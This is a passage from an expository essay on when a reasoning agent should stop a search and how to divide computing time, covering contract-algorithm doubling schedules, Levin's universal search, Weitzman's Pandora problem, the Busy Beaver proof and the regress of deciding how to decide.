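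Every computable cut-off time is an algorithm of this kind. Calude and Stay's bound of $2^{-k}$ therefore can't be the share of actual N-bit programs on which their cut-off fails, at least not for every k and N. It only bounds the probability of a late halt under the assumed distribution. Calude and Dumitrescu's guarantee still holds because any single distribution over all halting programs gives almost all its probability to some finite set of them, so the long programs, on which a cut-off fails most often, get little probability.

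Hamkins and Miasnikov (2005) prove, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, that one algorithm correctly decides almost all cases for a certain kind of Turing machine. This seems to contradict the point above, but they note that the proof depends on the details of the model. It works for machines whose tape has an end on one side because, as Bienvenu and colleagues explain, most of these machines soon fall off the end. An agent learns little about a deliberate search from the fact that most randomly assembled machines break down quickly.

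### Do proof searches follow a pattern?

An agent looking for a proof may have better evidence than an agent watching an arbitrary program, because it can compare its search with other proof searches. In *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs*, Zenil (2012) collected data on such searches by having an automatic theorem prover try to prove or refute simple formulas from many small sets of axioms. The prover settled 91% of the 97,727 cases in one step and 99% within nine, and the longest took 17. Zenil suggested using such figures to set time limits for theorem provers.

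The totals don't show how the prover's chance of settling a case changed from step to step, which matters for deciding when to stop. Of the cases still unsettled after two steps, the prover settled only 7.5% at the third. Of those still unsettled after eight steps, it settled 64% at the ninth. An agent that gave up after a disappointing third step would have stopped just before its chances improved, which is the kind of mistake that comes from looking only one step ahead.

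These were tiny formulas, most of them trivial, and Zenil found no candidate for an independent statement among them. The prover therefore settled every case in the data, but an agent working on a hard conjecture has to allow for a search that never succeeds. Zenil also warns against extrapolating from small systems. A different prover found proofs for only 12% of 1,000 random assertions. An agent using such statistics has to decide which past searches resemble its own, and very few resemble an attempt to settle a famous conjecture.

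### How good do the probabilities have to be?

An agent can therefore make only a rough judgement about a famous conjecture, but in the example with a prize of 1,000, that is often enough. If the right value of p is 0.5, an agent that believes it is 0.9 doubles its limit to 438 steps, and one that believes it is 0.2 stops after 81 failures. Both still get more than 70% of the possible gain. Larger errors do more damage. An agent that believes p is 0.1 never starts, and one that believes it is 0.999 has an expected loss of 3, though it still gives up after 906 failures. An agent never gives up only if it believes p is 1, because Bayes' rule can't lower a probability of 1.

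## How should computing time be divided among methods and problems?

The search in the main example produces nothing until it succeeds, and the agent has nothing else to work on. More often, a computation gives a usable answer early and improves it with more time. A navigation program, for example, can suggest a decent route after one second and a better one after ten. An agent also usually has several problems waiting and several methods for each, so it has to decide how much time to give each method on each problem.

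### Answers that improve with time

In the late 1980s Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, who worked on planning under time pressure, introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for an algorithm that returns an answer whenever someone interrupts it, with answers that tend to improve with time. Horvitz's intensive-care program worked this way, since it always had an upper and a lower bound available and the gap between them kept shrinking. Shlomo Zilberstein later studied how to build larger systems from such algorithms.

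To plan with an anytime algorithm, an agent needs its performance profile, which gives the expected quality of the answer after each length of run. Designers usually estimate the profile by running the algorithm on many typical problems. Suppose that quality after t seconds is

$$q(t) = 1 - e^{-t/10},$$

that an answer of full quality is worth 100 units of utility, and that each second of computing lowers utility by 1. The agent's net utility if it stops at time t is

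$$100\left(1 - e^{-t/10}\right) - t.$$

Running longer improves the answer by $10e^{-t/10}$ units per second. Each second also loses the agent one unit, so it should stop when the improvement falls to 1, at t = 10 ln 10, or about 23 seconds. The answer then has a quality of 0.9, and the net utility is 67. Another 23 seconds would raise the quality to 0.99, adding 9 units, but the agent would lose 23 units to the delay.

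An agent can use the same comparison to divide its time between problems. Suppose it has 30 seconds for two problems with this profile, one worth 100 units and the other 50. It should shift time to the problem where another second adds more, until another second would add the same amount to either. That gives 18.5 seconds to the larger problem and 11.5 to the smaller, for a total of 118 units. An equal split gives 117, and spending all 30 seconds on the larger problem gives 95. The larger problem is worth twice as much but gets only seven more seconds, because each further second on a problem adds less than the last.

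### Not knowing when the interruption will come

Some algorithms need their running time set in advance. A chess program, for example, might choose how many moves to look ahead based on the time available, and produce no useful result if stopped halfway. Researchers call these contract algorithms, and those that can give a useful result whenever they are stopped interruptible algorithms. According to *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020), contract algorithms typically use simpler data structures and are often easier to write and maintain.

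An agent can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer contracts and keeping the result of the longest finished one. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) credits this method to Stuart Russell and Zilberstein, who published it in 1991. If the contracts last 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, they finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. An interruption is worst just before a contract finishes. Just before 15 seconds, the agent's best result comes from the 4-second contract, so it has used almost 3.75 times as much time as that result took. The ratio is almost 31/8, or about 3.9, just before the next contract finishes at 31 seconds, and it approaches 4 without reaching it as the contracts keep doubling.

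Doubling is the best choice among schedules in which each contract is b times as long as the last. Just before contract i + 1 finishes, the elapsed time is close to $b^{i+2}/(b-1)$ and the longest finished contract has length $b^i$. The ratio is therefore close to

$$\frac{b^2}{b-1},$$

which is smallest at b = 2, where it is 4. Tripling gives 4.5. With b = 1.5 the ratio is also 4.5, because the agent spends too much time on reruns that are hardly longer than the last.

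No other schedule does better either. Suppose that some schedule kept the ratio at or below r, with r less than 4. Write $S_i$ for the time at which contract i finishes, so that its length is $S_i - S_{i-1}$, and write $\rho_i$ for $S_{i+1}/S_i$. The assumption says that $S_{i+1} \le r(S_i - S_{i-1})$, and dividing by $S_i$ gives

$$\rho_i \le r\left(1 - \frac{1}{\rho_{i-1}}\right).$$

If r is less than 4, the right-hand side is always smaller than $\rho_{i-1}$, because $\rho^2 - r\rho + r$ is then positive for every ρ. So the numbers $\rho_i$ keep falling, but they can't fall below 1 because finishing times only increase. They must therefore approach a limit, where the two sides would have to be equal, which is impossible because $\rho^2 - r\rho + r$ is never zero. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), doubling schedules are also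 the only ones that achieve a ratio of 4, under very mild assumptions.

An agent that knows how much each second of computing reduces its utility can avoid this loss. With the profile above, it can run a 23-second contract and get a result of quality 0.9. If it has to be ready for an interruption at any time, then after 23 seconds it has, in the worst case, only the result of a contract a quarter as long, with a quality of 0.44.

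The ratio grows if the agent must be ready to answer any one of several problems. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) studies schedules for this case. If the agent takes n problems in turn and makes each contract b times as long as the last, the calculation above gives a ratio of $b^{n+1}/(b-1)$. The best b is (n + 1)/n, which makes the ratio 6.75 for two problems and about 9.5 for three.

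### Looking at the answer during the run

A performance profile is an average, and a particular run may go much better or worse. Around 2000, Eric Hansen and Zilberstein worked out how an agent should use what it observes during a run. They replaced the single curve with a table that gives the probability of each possible answer quality after a further period, given the current quality. A computer can work backwards from the longest permitted run to find, for each time and quality, whether it is best to stop or to continue, and how long to run before checking again. The calculation can include the time each check takes.

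Suppose that half of the agent's problems are easy, with quality $1 - e^{-t/5}$ after $t$ seconds, and half are hard, with quality $1 - e^{-t/20}$. The agent cannot tell which kind it has until it looks at the answer. A correct answer is again worth 100, and each second of computing still lowers utility by 1.

- If the agent never looks, its best plan is to run every problem for 21 seconds, which gives an average net utility of 60.8.
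- If it looks once after five seconds, it sees a quality of 0.63 on an easy problem and 0.22 on a hard one. It then stops easy problems after 15 seconds and hard ones after 32, for an average of 63.9.

Inspecting the answer once is therefore worth about 3.2 units of utility. If each inspection lowers utility by 1 unit, the agent should inspect once. Inspecting every second would lower utility by far more than the information adds.

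In this example, the agent gives hard problems more than twice as much time as easy ones. After 15 seconds, another second adds more than 2 units on the hard problem but less than 1 on the easy one. A rule that quit because of a disappointing answer or slow progress would stop work on the hard problem, even though more time helps more there.

### Searches with nothing to show

A search for a proof has no such curve, because the quality of its result is zero until the search succeeds, and it may never succeed. A partial proof of Goldbach's conjecture doesn't settle it, and neither does checking a trillion numbers without finding a counterexample. Looking at the answer during the run doesn't help, because there is no intermediate answer to assess.

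Such a search needs something else to return when its time runs out. One possibility is a default action, like the "pass" in Halpern and Pass's prime-number example. The other is a probability. If someone interrupts the search in the main example and asks whether an answer exists, the agent can guess "no". Before the search begins, this guess is right half the time. After n steps, the agent either has the answer or guesses "no", and it is right with probability

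$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.99^n,$$

which is 82% after 100 steps and 93% after 200. This is a smooth performance profile of the same kind as before, from a search that may have found nothing at all.

The profile's usefulness depends on what the utility function rewards. An engineer who must decide today whether to rely on a program can act on 93%, but that figure is of no use to someone who wants a proof for its own sake, or to Tuisov's agent that may stop only with proof. A route-finding program of this kind may already have found the shortest route but must keep computing until it has ruled out every alternative. If no proof exists, for example because a statement is independent of the agent's axioms, an agent under this rule computes forever. An agent that has a default action or a probability avoids this if its utility function gives some weight to acting without proof.

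A flat profile also changes how the agent should divide its time. When each extra second adds less than the last, the agent can move seconds between problems until an extra second would help each one equally. But if two searches each need 20 seconds and the agent has 30, it will finish neither by splitting the time equally, though it has enough time to finish one.

### Taking turns

Often the agent doesn't know how long each search will take, or whether it will ever end. If the agent runs the searches one after another, the first may run forever, and then the others would never start. The agent can prevent this by running a few steps of each in turn, like the algorithm that lists all the programs that halt.

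With a finite number of programs, it can give each one step in turn. With an endless list, it can give program 1 every second step, program 2 every fourth, program 3 every eighth, and so on. The first sixteen steps are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

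Program k takes its Tth step at step $2^{k-1}(2T - 1)$ of the schedule, so every program that halts does so after a finite wait, even if other programs run forever. For example, suppose program 1 never halts, program 2 halts on its third step and program 3 halts on its second. Program 2 then finishes at step 10 of the schedule and program 3 at step 12.

Clark's agent gets stuck because it spends every step on a single endless task. In the schedule above, the endless program 1 uses half of the agent's time, which is a heavy loss, but the other half is left for everything else.

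Interleaving can delay results when all the programs would have finished anyway. If an agent runs two ten-step programs in sequence, they finish at steps 10 and 20. If it alternates between them, they finish at steps 19 and 20, so one finishes much later and neither finishes earlier. Interleaving is mainly useful as protection against long or endless runs, so an agent that knows its programs are short should run them in sequence.

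### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin used interleaving to construct a method that is, in a certain sense, as fast as any other. It applies to problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a number or a proof of a given theorem. Instead of choosing an algorithm, Levin's method runs all of them, giving more time to the shorter ones. One version works in rounds:

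1. Write programs in a code of zeros and ones in which no program is the beginning of another. The sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over all programs p, where $\ell(p)$ is the length of p in bits, is then at most 1.
2. In round i, run each program p of at most i bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, starting from the beginning each time. This includes checking whatever the program produces.
3. Stop as soon as a program produces a solution that passes the check. Otherwise go on to round i + 1.

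Round i takes at most $2^i$ steps in total, because of the sum in step 1. Now suppose that some program p can find a solution and check it in t steps. It succeeds at the latest in the first round that allows it t steps, and since the allowance doubles from round to round, that round has fewer than $2 \cdot 2^{\ell(p)}\,t$ steps. All the rounds up to that one add up to less than twice as much, so the search takes fewer than

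$$4 \cdot 2^{\ell(p)} \cdot t$$

steps (ignoring the work of switching between programs). The factor of 4 has the same origin as in contract scheduling, since each round is a contract twice as long as the last.

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including ones that nobody has thought of. For a given p, the factor $4 \cdot 2^{\ell(p)}$ doesn't grow with the size of the problem. If the best method takes time proportional to $n^2$ for problems of size n, so does Levin's.

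But the constant is enormous. If the fast program is 30 bits long and runs in a thousandth of a second, universal search may take 50 days. At 100 bits, which is still very short for a program that does anything clever, it may take $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ years. Universal search is therefore useful mainly as a proof that such a method exists.

An agent can give program p any share w(p) of its time, whatever the program's length, provided that the shares add up to no more than 1. A program that needs t steps will then finish after about t/w(p) steps in total. So if past experience suggests that one method is by far the most promising, the agent can give it half of the time. That method then takes only twice as long as it would alone, and if it never finishes, the other half of the time is still available for other methods.

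Levin's method stops only if there is a solution to find. If it searches for a proof or counterexample of a statement that has neither, every program fails and the rounds go on forever. The method divides time well but has no rule for when to stop, so the agent still has to weigh the chance of success against the computing time each round takes.

### Which project should come first?

Economists have studied a version of the problem that includes deciding when to stop. In 1979 Martin Weitzman considered a searcher, whom he called Pandora, with several closed boxes. Opening box i costs $c_i$ and reveals an uncertain prize $x_i$. The prizes are independent. She can open as many boxes as she likes, one at a time, but keeps only the best prize. She has to decide in which order to open the boxes and when to stop.

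Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value $z_i$, which is the number that satisfies

$$c_i = E\left[\max(x_i - z_i,\, 0)\right].$$

Box $i$ has a reservation value $z_i$, defined so that if Pandora already held a prize worth $z_i$, her average gain from opening the box would equal what she pays to open it. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation value next, and to stop when the best prize so far is worth at least as much as the reservation value of every unopened box.

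Suppose an agent has two methods for the same problem, and trying either one lowers its utility by 10. Method A always gives a result worth 50. Method B gives a result worth 200 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. If the agent could try only one method, A would be better, with an expected net gain of 40 compared with 30 for B. But the reservation value is 40 for A and 150 for B, so the agent should try B first, and then try A only if B fails. The expected net gain is 62, compared with 60 if it tries A first and then B. The difference of 2 comes from the 20% of cases in which B works and the agent doesn't need to try A.

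If every method yields the same prize $V$ when it succeeds, and method $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and uses computing time worth $c_i$, its reservation value is $V - c_i/p_i$. The agent should then start with the method that has the highest $p_i/c_i$ and leave out any method for which $p_iV$ is less than $c_i$. A very quick test that is unlikely to succeed can therefore come before a slow one that is more likely to succeed.

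Each reservation value depends only on its own box, so the agent can calculate the values separately and use them to rank the boxes. This method depends on the requirement that Pandora open a box before taking what is in it. Hay and colleagues show with a small example that computations don't always have this restriction.

In their Example 4, an agent must take one of three actions. The first has a utility of −1.5 or 1.5, with equal chances, and the second has a utility of 0.25 or 1.75, also with equal chances. The third has a known utility λ. For 0.2 units, the agent can compute the exact utility of the first action, and for another 0.2 that of the second. It can also take an action without computing anything about it. There are only nine possible states of knowledge, so one can work out the best policy by hand. These are the expected net utilities for two values of λ, if the agent continues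 optimally after its first choice:

| λ | Act at once | Compute the first action's utility first | Compute the second action's utility first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.15 |

The agent should start with the first action when λ is 0 and with the second when λ is 0.8. The change happens at λ = 0.4. The two rows differ only in the third action, and the agent doesn't need to compute anything about that one. So no method that scores each computation separately can always put them in the right order.

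The agent intends to take the second action anyway, since that action's average utility is 1. Computing the action's exact utility helps only if the result is bad and the agent has a better alternative. If λ is 0, the alternatives are poor, so the agent does better to find out whether the first action is worth 1.5. If λ is 0.8, the agent has a good fallback and gains a lot by switching to it when the second action turns out to be worth only 0.25.

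Under Weitzman's rules, the agent would have to compute an action's utility before taking that action. The reservation values would be 1.1 for the first action and 1.35 for the second, and the agent would compute the second action's utility first for any λ below 1.35. Weitzman's rule therefore suits projects that yield nothing until the agent has carried them out, such as attempts to prove a theorem. The agent has to consider computations that only inform a choice together, which itself takes computing time.

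Weitzman's boxes also take a known effort to open, whereas a search may never end. The agent can treat each further thousand steps of a search as a box, but the boxes are no longer independent, because failure in one lowers the chance of success in the next.

### How 181 million machines got their answers

The largest practical attempt to divide time among programs that may never halt is the search for the fifth busy beaver value. Proving that no five-state machine halts after more than 47,176,870 steps requires showing, for each one, either that it halts by then or that it never halts. No single test can do this for machines of every size, so volunteers wrote partial tests for the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online project that the programmer Tristan Stérin started in 2022. In 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete, computer-checked proof. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver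 value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof works.

A five-state, two-symbol machine can be written down in about 16.7 trillion ways, but most of them differ only in the names of the states or in rules that the machine never uses. The proof avoids these duplicates by starting with an empty list of rules. It runs the machine until it reaches a missing rule, then branches into a separate machine for each rule that could fill the gap. If a machine will never halt, the gaps left in its list don't matter. This method reduced the number of machines to 181,385,789.

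Each machine then went through a sequence of tests. Every test finishes and outputs "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown" (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*). If the result was "unknown", the machine went on to the next test.

| Stage | Machines settled | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| Loop test, up to 130 steps | 175,318,263 | 6,067,526 |
| Pattern test, five settings | 5,889,962 | 177,564 |
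| Loop test again, up to 4,100 steps | 55,545 | 122,019 |
| Pattern test, six more settings | 113,767 | 8,252 |
| Methods chosen for particular machines | 8,252 | 0 |

The loop test runs a machine for a limited number of steps and checks whether it has halted or begun to repeat itself, either in the same place or steadily further along the tape. With a limit of 130 steps, it settled almost 97% of the machines. The proof used the loop test again, with a higher limit, only after the pattern test had settled most of the remaining machines.

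To prove that a machine never halts, the pattern test and most of the later ones look for a set of conditions that includes the machine's starting condition and none in which it halts. Each step from a condition in the set must also lead to a condition in the set. For example, the even numbers are such a set for a program that starts at 0, keeps adding 2, and halts if it reaches 7, so that program never halts. The pattern test builds its set from the short strings of symbols that can occur on the tape.

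For the last 8,252 machines, the proof contains a list of which method to use on each.

- A test that looks for repeated blocks of symbols settled 6,577.
- The pattern test settled another 1,413, with settings picked for each machine.
- Plain simulation showed that 183 halt, one of them after exactly 47,176,870 steps.
- Sets described by small automata, which contributors had found beforehand and the proof only had to verify, took care of 40.
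- Two needed a loop test of up to 1,050,000 steps.
- Thirteen resisted every general test, so people wrote a separate proof for each.
- The other 24 behave like machines that already had a proof.

One of the thirteen, Skelet #1, falls into a loop only after more than $5 \times 10^{51}$ steps, so nobody could have discovered the loop by running the machine one step at a time. Another, Skelet #17, needed a proof of almost 7,000 lines.

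A time limit alone would have been a bad substitute for these tests. Of the machines still running after 4,100 steps, only about one in 730,000 ever halts. An agent that assumed none of them halt would have been wrong about only 183 of the 181 million machines, but one of those 183 is the record holder, so the agent would have got the busy beaver value wrong. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on the goal, and it would be excellent for someone who only had to bet on individual machines.

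Computers can now check the whole proof in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI system Claude in July 2026 to translate nearly all of it for a second proof checker, Lean, and the proofs for the last two machines were translated by 25 July.

### What remains for six states

The same method leaves about 33 billion six-state machines to examine. BusyBeaverWiki's list of undecided ones had 1,458,704 entries on 10 May 2023, 12,325 in June 2024, and 1,416 in November 2025. It fell from 999 to 797 during September 2026, which the wiki's monthly digest attributes largely to increasing use of AI solvers. By 30 October it had fallen to 608, counting machines as one if their answers are known to be the same.

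Contributors have both given old tests more time and invented new ones. According to BusyBeaverWiki, one contributor reran an existing program with much higher limits on a list of 2,728 undecided machines and settled 11. Later, a new test by mxdys settled 113 out of 1,534 when he first applied it. The later list should have been harder, so the comparison probably understates the new test's advantage. As in the main example, giving more time to a method that has already failed is often a poor use of computing time.

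Some of the remaining machines may be impossible to decide by any test. The best known is Antihydra, which in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, to give 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if and only if, at some point, there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and a model that treats them as random gives a probability of halting below $10^{-200{,}000{,}000}$. But nobody has proved that Antihydra never halts, and BusyBeaverWiki connects the question to a long-standing open problem about the powers of 3/2.

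Antihydra has a flat profile. Years of work have produced no proof, but the interim answer "it almost certainly never halts" is good enough for most agents, except any whose goal is the exact six-state value. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that bad models of this kind can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when someone has proved that it won't. For another six-state machine, the estimated chance of halting is 2/5, so even a good guess is of little use.

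Experts have a poor record of judging which of these searches are hopeless. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published the four-state value twenty years later, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. Blanchard and colleagues have since proved it, and they now predict, somewhat ironically, that nobody will ever prove the six-state value.

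## Does deciding how long to think need thinking of its own?

Every method for dividing computing time uses some of that time. While an agent calculates which search to run first, or when to look at an interim answer, it makes no progress on the problems it is trying to solve. So it has to decide how long to spend on that calculation, which requires another calculation, and so on without end.

This matters for Clark's argument because a fixed-utility agent gives up a hopeless search by weighing the value of another step against the resources it would use. If every such comparison first required another, the agent would never give up. Clark could even argue that boredom has an advantage in this respect, since people don't calculate whether to be bored.

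In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, pointed out that expected utility theory requires someone who bets on a remote digit of π to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the bet could pay. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

Lipman (1991) addresses Savage's question with an example in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. An agent can take $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent could try to work out whether the number is prime, but it may not know how hard the calculation is or whether its calculator can do it. It might first buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language, but it may be just as unsure which book to buy.

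In daily life, people eventually stop the regress and act. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) asks what makes it rational to stop there. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) still counts the regress among the paradoxes that a theory of limited agents has to solve.

### Do the levels ever settle?

An endless series of levels is not always a problem. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) calls a regress harmless if, after some level, adding more levels no longer changes the recommendation, and vicious if the recommendations never stop changing.

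He adapts his example of a vicious regress from *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (Mongin and Walliser, 1988). In it, a firm chooses how much to produce, and the most profitable output is 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high.

1. At the lowest level, the best rule is "produce 100 if wages are low and 60 if they are high".
2. The firm has to pay programmers to work out its rule, and a rule with two outputs costs more than a rule with one. The next level takes this into account. When wages are high, it recommends the rule "always produce 60", which leads to the same output for less money.
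3. But choosing "always 60" when wages are high and "always 100" when they are low is itself a rule with two results. Its cost counts only at the level above, which replaces it for the same reason, and so on.

Mongin writes that "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost" and concludes that it is sometimes positively irrational to optimize. The example supports a weaker conclusion, because the firm produces the same amount at every level and only the description of the rule it ought to use never settles. Mongin also points out that the regress would behave quite differently if the wage did not affect the costs at all levels at once.

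In other cases, the higher levels soon stop mattering because the calculations there are so cheap. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, use the same performance profile as the earlier example, $1 - e^{-t/10}$, but let each second of delay lower utility by c. The best running time is

$$t^* = \frac{\ln(0.1/c)}{0.1},$$

and they allow 0.01 seconds for working this out. If c is 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds. If the situation becomes more urgent and c doubles, it should run for only 2.23.

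Suppose c has doubled and the agent has to choose between keeping its old running time and calculating a new one. Its net utility would be −0.13 with the old time and 0.02 with the new one, so the calculation gains about 0.15 and uses up 0.0008. Skipping the calculation could save at most 0.0008, so if the agent spends more than 0.01 seconds wondering whether to do it, it has already lost more than it could save. An agent that routinely does the calculation can therefore ignore all higher levels of deliberation.

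Lipman's answer to Savage doesn't need the levels to get cheaper. He asks whether a theorist can write down a complete list of the agent's options that includes every way of thinking further about them. The theorist starts with the possible actions and adds all the procedures for reducing the agent's uncertainty about them. The agent is uncertain about those procedures too, so the theorist adds procedures for choosing among them, and continues. The list is complete if it is a set of options O for which

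$$O = D(S(O)),$$

where S(O) is the agent's uncertainty about the options in O, and D gives all the procedures for dealing with that uncertainty. Going up another level then adds nothing.

Lipman proves that levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are together complete under three conditions. Each computation must have only finitely many possible results, each must draw on a limited number of aspects of the agent's uncertainty, and the number of steps must be limited. Otherwise, the list leaves out some procedures. For example, a procedure that does a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, then one from level 3, and so on without end belongs to no numbered level. Lipman proves that adding further levels after all the numbered ones always eventually gives a complete list, provided that no single computation reveals too much. Without that assumption, the possible computations would outnumber any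 set of states meant to describe the agent's uncertainty, by the same argument of Cantor's that underlies Turing's proof.

The theorist uses these levels to find a consistent model, but the agent doesn't have to work through them. In that model, the agent just takes whichever option looks best to it. This removes the threat of paradox, but the agent may still choose badly. Lipman includes procedures that compute forever among the options, because an agent can't be expected to know which ones halt, so the option that looks best might never halt.

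### How hard the next level can be

Horvitz and Breese had a formula that a computer can evaluate almost instantly. Often there is no such formula, and finding the best way to think about a problem is harder than solving it. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, reports that Lin and colleagues proved this for a general class of problems. Sezener adds that an agent that already reasons well would often do better with no metareasoning than with perfect metareasoning, and that a little may be better than either. He compares this to training a neural network, where many rough adjustments usually give better results than calculating the best adjustment each time, because that calculation takes so long.

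In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm measured the difficulty of three tasks that most metareasoning systems would face.

**Dividing time between problems.** A newspaper company has delivery trucks in three cities and a program that improves their routes. It knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should instead spend all of them on the third city and save 4. Finding the best way to divide computing time is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It becomes easy if each further hour on a problem always adds less than the last, but many algorithms need a period of preparation before they produce anything,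 which breaks this condition.

**Choosing which action to examine.** In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig, and has time for only some of the available tests. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because copper would be worth less than the silver. If it doesn't, it should test for copper. Deciding which test comes first is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem with quickly checkable solutions, even if the robot can test each site only once and every site turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

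**Finding out what situation one is in.** A robot at the edge of a gap doesn't know whether it faces a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and a wrong guess would destroy it. If it has time for only one question, it should ask whether it is inside a building. If it has time for two, it should first drop something and listen for the impact, although that test would be useless on its own. Choosing which questions to ask in the time available is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit.

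These results concern finding the best possible plan in the worst cases. Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning, and suggest looking for approximate methods and easier special cases. Still, an agent that insisted on the best plan for its thinking could use up all its time looking for it.

If there is no limit on how far ahead an agent plans, its planning problem can even be undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 1999 for planning under uncertainty. Suppose an agent knows the probability of every effect of every action but can't observe what has happened so far. It wants a sequence of actions, of any finite length, that reaches its goal with a probability above some threshold. No algorithm can determine in every case whether such a plan exists. Like the halting problem, this problem is only semidecidable. An agent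 that tries longer and longer plans will find a good enough one if it exists, and otherwise will search forever.

A planner that accepted only a plan above the threshold, or a proof that none exists, could therefore get stuck in the way Clark describes, while a planner that used the best plan it had found by Friday would not. Madani and colleagues proved that the threshold question remains undecidable even if later rewards count for less, but in that case the agent can always compute an approximate answer, which is enough for most purposes. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, everything after the first thousand steps makes up only about 0.004% of the greatest possible total, so the agent can ignore it.

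### Judging the whole program

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard in 1995, which avoids the regress because it doesn't ask for the best way of making each decision. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compare it with three others:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action at once. No real agent can do this except in trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time.
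- An agent with calculative rationality eventually finds what would have been the best action when it started. A chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.
- An agent with metalevel rationality uses the best sequence of computations for each decision, without counting the time needed to find that sequence.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run.

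Suppose that the machine M can run the programs in a set $\mathcal{L}_M$, and that the agent may find itself in any environment E from a set $\mathbf{E}$, with probability p(E). A program is bounded optimal if it is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where

$$V(l, M, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, U(\text{what happens in } E \text{ when } M \text{ runs } l).$$

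The utility function applies to what happens in the world. If the program spends ten seconds deciding how to think, ten seconds pass in the world, and the utility of the result already reflects this. Mongin's objection that the time spent at a level is never counted at that level therefore doesn't apply, since V reflects the time the program spends at every level.

The main example, in which the agent should stop after 219 failures, shows how simple the best program can be. Suppose that one program updates its belief after every failure and compares the expected gain from another step with the utility lost by taking it, and that this reasoning increases the loss per step by 10%. Its best stopping point is then 209 failures, which gives an expected net gain of 276. Another program only counts failures and stops at 219. If counting takes no noticeable time, its expected net gain is 291. On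 a machine that can only run this search, no program does better than this one.

The counter is a fixed timer, so it makes no decision about whether to stop that a higher level could control. The agent's goal also doesn't change when the time is up. Russell and Subramanian note that an agent's program need not even represent the utility function, which is the standard by which the designer judges the program. If boredom has an advantage because it needs no calculation, a timer has the same advantage.

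A fixed timer isn't always best. If the search might turn up a lemma that makes success much more likely, a program that checks for one and then extends its search may be worth the extra time. The same formula shows which program is better, because it compares their total results.

Russell and Subramanian prove similar results for simple agents that choose from a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time t and a known expected quality q. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the procedure with the highest q among those that finish in time. If each second of delay lowers utility by c, the best program runs the procedure with the highest q − ct. In both cases the agent runs one procedure for a fixed time and then acts.

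### When the deadline is unknown

If the deadline could come at any moment, running several procedures in order of increasing quality is often better than running just one, because a rough answer is ready early. Russell and Subramanian tested this in a simulation of a machine that reads postcodes on letters, where the next letter may arrive before the machine finishes the previous one. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, on the same hardware.

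Working out the best sequence requires knowing how likely the deadline is at each moment. To do without this, Russell and Subramanian relax their standard in the way that computer scientists do when they compare algorithms only up to a constant factor. A program l is asymptotically bounded optimal if there are numbers k and $n_0$ such that, for every other program l′ and every $n > n_0$,

$$V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

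Here n measures the environment's complexity, V* is the program's value in the worst environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine running k times as fast. So the program's only serious fault is that it needs a faster machine.

One program can meet this standard for every deadline at once. The construction uses the doubling method for contract algorithms:

1. Take a unit of time shorter than any of the available procedures.
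2. For deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, find the best program for that known deadline.
3. Run these programs one after another and keep the best result so far.

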